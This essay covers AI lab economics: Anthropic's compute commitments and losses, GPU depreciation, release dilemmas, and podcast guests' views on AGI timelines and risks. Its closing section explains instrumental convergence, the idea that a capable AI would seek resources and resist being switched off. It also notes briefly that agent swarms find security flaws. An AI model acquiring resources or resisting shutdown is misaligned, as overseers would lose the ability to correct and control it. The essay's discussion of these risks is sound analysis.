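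The contracts have grown too. Rao described five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027, up to five gigawatts from Amazon for more than $100 billion, and a new deal for SpaceX's Colossus data center in Memphis. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* confirms the capacity figures. According to inter.capital, the first SpaceX contract runs until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, with a 90-day exit for either side. Forlini reported that by October Anthropic's SpaceX deals were worth up to $120.5 billion and it had added AMD as a chip supplier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put the Google commitment at $121.3 billion and the total at $895.4 billion.

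That total is about 11 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the October rate. It is spread over many years, and only $70 billion falls due in the next 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But if revenue stopped growing, that $70 billion would take seven-eighths of it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stressed that Anthropic has to pay even though its customers can leave whenever they like.

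So far, having too little compute has been the more expensive problem. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity it books years ahead, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which the business would have made a profit. But Sacra calculates that revenue per dollar of compute, Rao's preferred measure, fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in one quarter.

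### The case that the spending pays

Baker finds it strange that people still debate whether AI spending earns a return. The largest buyers of GPUs publish audited accounts, and he says their return on invested capital is higher than before they increased their spending. Some of the increase comes from lower costs, and much of the rest comes from moving advertising and recommendation systems onto GPUs, which made those systems more effective.

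But ROIC is an average for the whole company, so it can hide a poor return on new investment. A company that earns $30 billion on $100 billion of capital has a return of 30%. If it spends $50 billion on GPUs and its profit rises to $46 billion, its ROIC rises slightly, to about 31%. If $10 billion of the increase would have come anyway, the GPUs earned $6 billion, a return of 12%. Gains from better advertising are real returns, but they are little evidence that chatbots or frontier models are profitable. Baker himself feared an "air gap" of perhaps three quarters in which companies would use their new Blackwells for training and earn nothing from them.

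He was reassured by results outside the technology industry. C.H. Robinson, which matches freight with trucks, used to take 15 to 45 minutes to quote a price and answered only 60% of requests. With AI it answered all of them within seconds, and its shares rose about 20% after it reported earnings. The gain is specific, though it comes from one company in a business that suits automation unusually well.

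Anthropic is better evidence, because AI is its whole business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Baker had guessed in May that it was already generating cash. Of the company's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year, $94 billion was an accounting charge on notes it had issued that convert into shares. The recorded cost of those notes rose with the company's value. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

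Baker expected usage-based pricing to keep revenue growing. A former telecom analyst, he recalled that mobile phones were a great growth business while customers paid for extra minutes, but stopped being one when everyone moved to unlimited plans. AI pricing is moving the opposite way, from flat fees to usage. Most of Anthropic's revenue now comes from tokens consumed, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). One person can run 100 agents, and each adds to the bill.

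Rao adds that business customers buy more whenever a model improves. He says an employee who does in a day what takes an equally capable colleague a week is worth far more. Usage also rose far more than Anthropic had expected when it cut the price of its Opus models. Rijo reports that by September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as before.

Baker's forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would pass $200 billion of ARR in 2026 now looks much too high. Even if he meant their combined ARR, OpenAI would need about $120 billion on top of Anthropic's estimated $80 billion, and in August OpenAI's reported run rate was still below Anthropic's $65 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which suggests that the premium for frontier models is under some pressure.

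### Reasons for caution

Martin Casado claims that money now turns directly into technical progress, which could be good or bad news for investors. A lab with more money can get ahead, but so can its rival, so neither can safely stop spending. Baker calls this a prisoner's dilemma, strengthened by the labs' belief in superintelligence. He thought the cost of Blackwell and Rubin would eventually force the labs to look harder at returns.

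Ramtin Naimi asks whether the market resembles that of 2019 or 2021. Someone who bought technology shares in 2019 had two very good years ahead, while a buyer in late 2021 was about to lose a lot of money. Both would have seen rising prices and excited investors. Anthropic's accounts don't settle the question for Naimi, who mostly invests in young companies, because a lab with no revenue can fail even if the largest labs do well.

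Cliff Sosin doesn't invest in the AI build-out. He owns companies that benefit from cheap intelligence, so he doesn't need the data centers to be profitable. After 2000, many of the companies that had laid fiber went bankrupt, and internet companies then used the cheap capacity. An investor can therefore believe AI will change the economy without wanting to own the chips.

Baker's biggest worry in December, apart from scaling laws failing or superintelligence earning little, was AI that runs on phones. He thought a bulkier phone with more memory could, within three years, run a cut-down version of a model such as Gemini 5 or Grok 4 at 30 to 60 tokens per second, for free. Apple could then send only the hardest questions to the cloud. If most people found the phone's model good enough, much of the demand for data centers would disappear.

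Phone AI looks less threatening for now. Anthropic earns most of its money from heavy use by businesses, and a phone couldn't run 100 agents at once. A phone that runs AI would also need more of the memory that data centers are already buying. In the May conversation, one of the two men said he was less worried about phone AI than before. The transcript attributes the remark to O'Shaughnessy, but it fits Baker better.

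### How long a GPU lasts

Some skeptics say that a GPU is useful for only one or two years and that companies overstate their profits by assuming longer. Baker expects 10 to 15 years. His reason is that operators can now split inference between chips. One chip reads the question and its context, which engineers call prefill, and another writes the answer, which they call decode. An old Hopper could keep doing prefill while a faster specialized chip does the decoding. (Baker's firm has invested in Cerebras, which makes such chips.)

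The answer matters a great deal to profits. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole $50 billion in Baker's earlier example goes on chips.

| Useful life | Depreciation per year | Left from $25 billion of revenue, before other costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $25 billion | Nothing |
| 5 years | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| 10 years | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| 15 years | $3.3 billion | $21.7 billion |

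Most of the difference comes from whether a chip stays useful for two years or five, and the skeptics who say two seem to be wrong. O'Shaughnessy told Rao that the rental price of an H100, a Hopper chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, had fallen and then risen again. The price wouldn't have risen in the chip's fourth year if it were worthless after two. Rao also said that Anthropic gives older chips the jobs they do best.

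Baker's upper figure is much harder to defend, partly because of his own argument about power. If a site has a fixed supply of electricity, an old chip uses power that could produce several times as many tokens in a new one, so the owner may replace it while it still works. If power becomes plentiful, the owner can keep the old chip, but rivals can also add capacity, and its rental price will probably fall. Baker said lenders had assumed chips would last three or four years, and that longer lives could bring borrowing costs down to 5 or 6%, from a little over 7% for the chip-rental company CoreWeave. Lenders offering those lower rates would be relying on a working life that no modern AI chip has yet reached.

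### Who keeps the profit

In May, Baker and O'Shaughnessy discussed AI as five layers: energy, data centers, chips, models and applications. The first four were making money, but Baker said AI had so far destroyed value at the application layer, because older software companies had lost more than new ones had gained. He thought this would change if cheaper models became good enough, since application companies could then keep more of what their customers pay.

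Ben Thompson's theory from 2020 is that whoever owns the relationship with users gains power over suppliers. Google gained that power over websites, which compete for the visitors it sends. But an AI lab's main suppliers are a few powerful companies, which are much harder to play off against each other.

Anthropic is far from having that kind of control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own needs first or learn from its orders. It is now trying to reduce its dependence on them through Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the sites and power and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The leases should give it cheaper compute than the short-term deals that hurt its third quarter, but they commit it to $125.2 billion of rent over five years.

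## What the guests expect of AGI and which risks they name

The views on AGI below are those of individual guests, as *Invest Like the Best* has no forecast of its own. They come from its episodes unless otherwise noted. In these statements, the guests rarely define AGI, and none gives a date for it.

### The guests by date

Chetan Puttagunta and Modest Proposal discussed AGI at some length in *Capital, Compute & AI Scaling*, a December 2024 episode of Invest Like the Best. The chapter list shows 11 minutes on "AGI and Future Prospects" and almost seven on "Philosophical Questions on AGI and ASI". The introduction is about scaling and investing and mentions neither AGI nor ASI.

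A year later, Gavin Baker asked what superintelligence would earn. In the Versolexis transcript, he calls this the most interesting question of all. He said the people running the labs have a "religious belief" that they will reach ASI, and that almost all of them want to live forever and think ASI will help. He also began to raise the possibility that humans have already pushed physics, biology and chemistry to their limits, but didn't finish the thought. If they have, a superintelligence might find little left to discover.

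Baker's examples of progress that December were modest. Gemini 3 had booked him a restaurant table, the first time it had done something for him other than research or teaching. Booking a family vacation would be much harder, because the model would have to remember everyone's preferences and do work that might take a person three or four hours.

By May 2026 Baker was saying, "I think we are very close to ASI." He didn't define ASI. In The Transcript Desk's version he talks about models with IQs of 300, 400 and eventually 600, but those numbers don't mean much because IQ tests compare people with each other. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so a score of 400 would be 20 standard deviations above average, and no one scores that high to calibrate the test against. It's therefore hard to say what would prove Baker right or wrong.

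Other guests use the words differently. Gabe Stengel's September 2026 episode, *Building Investing Superintelligence*, is about software for finance firms. Scott Wu thinks we already have AGI, according to the notes for his episode of another podcast, Cheeky Pint (*Cognition CEO Scott Wu on acquiring Windsurf, AI replacing engineers*). Alex Sacerdote argued in mid-2026 that AI was still early on its S-curve, the usual path of slow, then fast, then slow growth. But the chapters of The Transcript Desk's *Why the AI Boom Is Just Getting Started* suggest that he mostly meant business adoption, which could be early whether or not ASI is close.

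### Baker's three uncertainties

In May, Baker named three open questions that he thought mattered most for AI investors.

Baker thinks the biggest risk to "all of AI" is an exception to the "bitter lesson". The computer scientist Richard Sutton used that phrase in 2019 for a pattern in AI research, in which general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. In Baker's version, more compute will always beat human ingenuity. He worries that this may stop being true once the ingenuity isn't human. A superintelligence would probably want to be smarter and have more resources, and one way to get there is to make itself more efficient. Clever design might then matter more than extra chips for a while.

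Strictly speaking, that wouldn't contradict Sutton, since the clever design would come from a system built with enormous amounts of compute. Baker fears that demand for chips will fall. If a model needs a tenth of the compute per answer, total demand falls unless people ask for at least ten times as many answers. So far they have asked for more, and chips have stayed scarce despite the 60-fold yearly fall in costs that Dylan Patel estimated. Baker gave an example of investors worrying too early. In March 2026 TurboQuant, a Google method for saving memory, helped push down AI shares, but he couldn't find a single AI engineer who thought it would reduce demand for memory chips.

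His second question is whether customers will keep paying extra for frontier models. Baker believes Nvidia could get close to the frontier with an open model of its own whenever it wanted, which would make it harder for labs to charge that premium. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) describes a chart that put Anthropic's most capable model at only 11% of the company's revenue, which is some evidence that the premium is limited.

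The third is continual learning, meaning a model that keeps learning from experience after its release. Baker said that a child learns from touching a fire once, while today's model has to touch it a million times, and its designers then have to put a fire into the next training run. Labs use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a crude substitute. Baker thinks true continual learning would probably require the model to adjust its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) as it works. He said people seemed confident that it was "just around the corner", and that it would bring "a really fast takeoff".

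He didn't explain how one would lead to the other. The usual argument is that AI systems can share what they learn. If 100,000 copies of a model each learn something at work and pool the results, the next day every copy has the experience of all of them, including experience of AI research. The pace depends on how well the lessons combine and how much of the research still has to wait for large training runs.

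### Two prisoner's dilemmas

Baker sees the labs' spending as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In his view, each lab is terrified that it is "gone forever" if it slows down and its competitors don't. He said Microsoft hesitated for about six weeks in early 2025 and probably regrets it, because a company that hesitates loses its place in the queue for chips.

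This is why his question about the value of superintelligence matters. If spending another $50 billion raises a lab's chance of building it first by five percentage points, the spending makes sense only if the prize is worth more than $1 trillion. If every rival spends the same amount, the chances don't change and each lab is $50 billion poorer. If superintelligence turns out to earn only $400 billion, none of them should have entered the race at that price.

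An agreement to slow down would be one way out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the labs to "pace the frontier", and his latest essay sets out what legislation should include, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that such calls may be sincere but points out that a slower pace would also help the leading labs strategically by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that their models' progress has created.

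Baker's newer dilemma is whether to let outside customers use the best model at all. Selling access brings in revenue but lets competitors copy the model through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Someone had told Baker that DeepSeek needed only 150,000 examples of another model's reasoning for one of its releases. He thought Anthropic had held back its Mythos model partly to prevent distillation and partly because the company lacked the compute to serve it.

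If all the leading labs kept their best models private, Chinese labs would have much less to copy. But a lab that released its own would have the best model on the market. It would earn more, buy more compute and pull ahead, until the others released theirs too. The table shows this as a game between two labs. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters (higher is better).

| | Lab B withholds | Lab B releases |
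|---|---|---|
| **Lab A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B withholds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by withholding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by withholding. So A releases either way. B reasons the same way, so both get 2, although both would get 3 if they both withheld.

The table may have the payoffs in the wrong order. Labs have huge compute bills, so two labs that both withhold their models might earn less than two that both release them. In that case there is no dilemma, and releasing is better for everyone. A lab that withholds alone might also do better than the table assumes if its private model speeds up its research enough. A lab can also sell one model and keep a stronger one for itself, which is roughly what has happened. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz calls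 the latest frontier model, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing unreleased models.

### Hard limits and a slowdown

Cliff Sosin is more reserved about what intelligence can do. According to Invest Like the Best, he argued in his October 2026 episode that there are hard limits to what even the smartest AI can predict. *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, by Sébastien, summarizes an essay in which Sosin makes a similar case. He argues that reasoning fills the space between facts people already know. AI can reason its way to an answer in law, coding and mathematics because the rules are consistent, and it will quickly dominate those fields. In biology, materials and economics, somebody has to run the experiment or wait for the clinical trial. Sosin still expects an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, but not an overnight singularity.

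The episode also has a chapter on chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow quickly. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains how chaos can limit the performance of any intelligence, using pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times and is as large as the disks. More intelligence doesn't help, because nobody can measure the ball's starting position more precisely than the size of an atom.

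But a good pinball player doesn't need to predict 12 bounces, because she can watch the ball and use the flippers. Similarly, an AI that can't forecast an economy a year ahead might still react to events much faster than its rivals. Sosin's point about experiments seems stronger. Automated laboratories can run thousands of tests at once, but they can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

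The title of Martin Casado's November 2026 episode includes "AI's Slowdown", but Colossus's description and chapter list don't specify what is slowing, and the last chapter is called "Why This Is an Industrial Revolution". In a16z's *AI's Capital Flywheel* (2026), Casado and his colleague Sarah Wang described a loop in which a lab raises money, spends it on compute, makes a breakthrough and raises more. The loop would slow if each round of spending bought a smaller improvement or if investors became reluctant. Either could delay AGI, but the title alone is weak evidence that Casado expects a delay.

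### An outside forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is much more specific than any of these guests. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

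Baker's "very close" fits that forecast, but also many others. Sosin's view conflicts with it less than it seems to, because he could accept the date and still disagree about what happens next. An AI could be better than any living biologist and still have to wait for trial results.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the investment fund Situational Awareness, expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). His fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026. The loss is weak evidence about whether his date is right, but it shows that having a view on superintelligence is far from knowing which shares to own.

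### The risks they name

Wu made the most specific prediction. In the episode of 24 November 2026, he said that major breaches at some of the world's largest companies and government agencies were almost inevitable within six to 12 months, or by late November 2027. According to the notes from Colossus, his reason is that AI agents working in swarms are finding flaws that have gone unnoticed for years. He expects the attackers to lose in the long run. Large breaches happen in most years anyway, so a fair test of the prediction would require evidence that AI agents played a big part. Wu has something to gain from the warning, since Cognition sells coding agents and one chapter of the episode is about bringing AI defense to large companies.

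Ball (2026) shared the concern in *Security Armageddon*, listing recent failures at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan and the US aviation regulator. He doubted that all of them were cyberattacks but thought a real crisis was not far off. Turning a software weakness into a working attack used to take time. As AI shortens that time, companies have to rush out fixes, which can themselves cause outages. In early December, US agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in existing cryptography while testing unreleased models, though they saw no immediate threat to the public. These findings support Wu's claim that AI can find flaws that experts have missed, although they did not involve a breach.

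Baker expects criminals to make video calls in which they perfectly imitate someone's child or parent and ask for a million dollars. He advises families and companies to agree on a safe word in person, with all their devices left behind, and to choose one that nobody could guess or coax out of them.

Baker was also increasingly worried about political violence. Someone had thrown Molotov cocktails at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Baker feared more attacks on people associated with AI as the technology became a political issue.

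He believed that Ukraine was starting to win its war mainly because of its battlefield AI, and he wondered how China would respond to an American lead. One of the two men (O'Shaughnessy, according to the transcript) suggested that AI dominance might instead bring another Pax Americana, like the one after 1945, when only America had the atomic bomb. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because that monopoly lasted four years and the best Chinese open models are only months behind.

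Baker likes usage-based pricing as an investor but expects it to make access to AI unequal. He called the move "so bullish for AI", then said it was "sad for the world", because people who can't afford it won't have the best models. He thought a subscription of $250 to $300 a month was no longer enough to see what frontier AI could do.

The guests discuss jobs mostly in terms of efficiency. In December Baker said that AI already handled more than half of customer support at some big companies, in an industry worth $400 billion. In May he thought many companies were delaying layoffs until after the November midterm elections. The investor Brad Gerstner and Geoffrey Canada discussed one possible response, investment accounts that start every American newborn with $1,000 in the S&P 500. They see these accounts as the basis of a new social contract in which every child owns part of the gains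 from AI. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by age 18, which is a useful start but wouldn't replace a lost wage without much larger deposits.

### Alignment and loss of control

AI safety researchers worry most about systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend and that people can no longer correct. Baker didn't raise this as a risk in May, even though he thinks superintelligence is very close. When O'Shaughnessy asked him in December for reasons to doubt the boom, he named threats to demand for compute, such as AI on phones, rather than loss of control.

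Baker said that a superintelligence would probably first want more intelligence and more resources. Safety researchers have predicted this since at least 2008, and the idea later became known as "instrumental convergence". Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system might try to acquire them, and resist being switched off, whatever its goal is. Safety researchers see this as a central reason to fear losing control of AI, but Baker mentions it only because a more efficient AI might need fewer chips.

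Noah Shinn's September 2026 episode has a chapter called "Alignment and the Business Model", which seems to be about advertising. Shinn refuses to sell ads in Instinct because he believes a personal agent should never influence users against their own interests. This is a narrow but real alignment problem, since people give Instinct access to their credit cards and inboxes. Wu's episode devotes almost eight minutes to "How Dangerous Are Agent Swarms?", but the notes link swarms to security flaws and attackers, not to agents that escape their owners' control.
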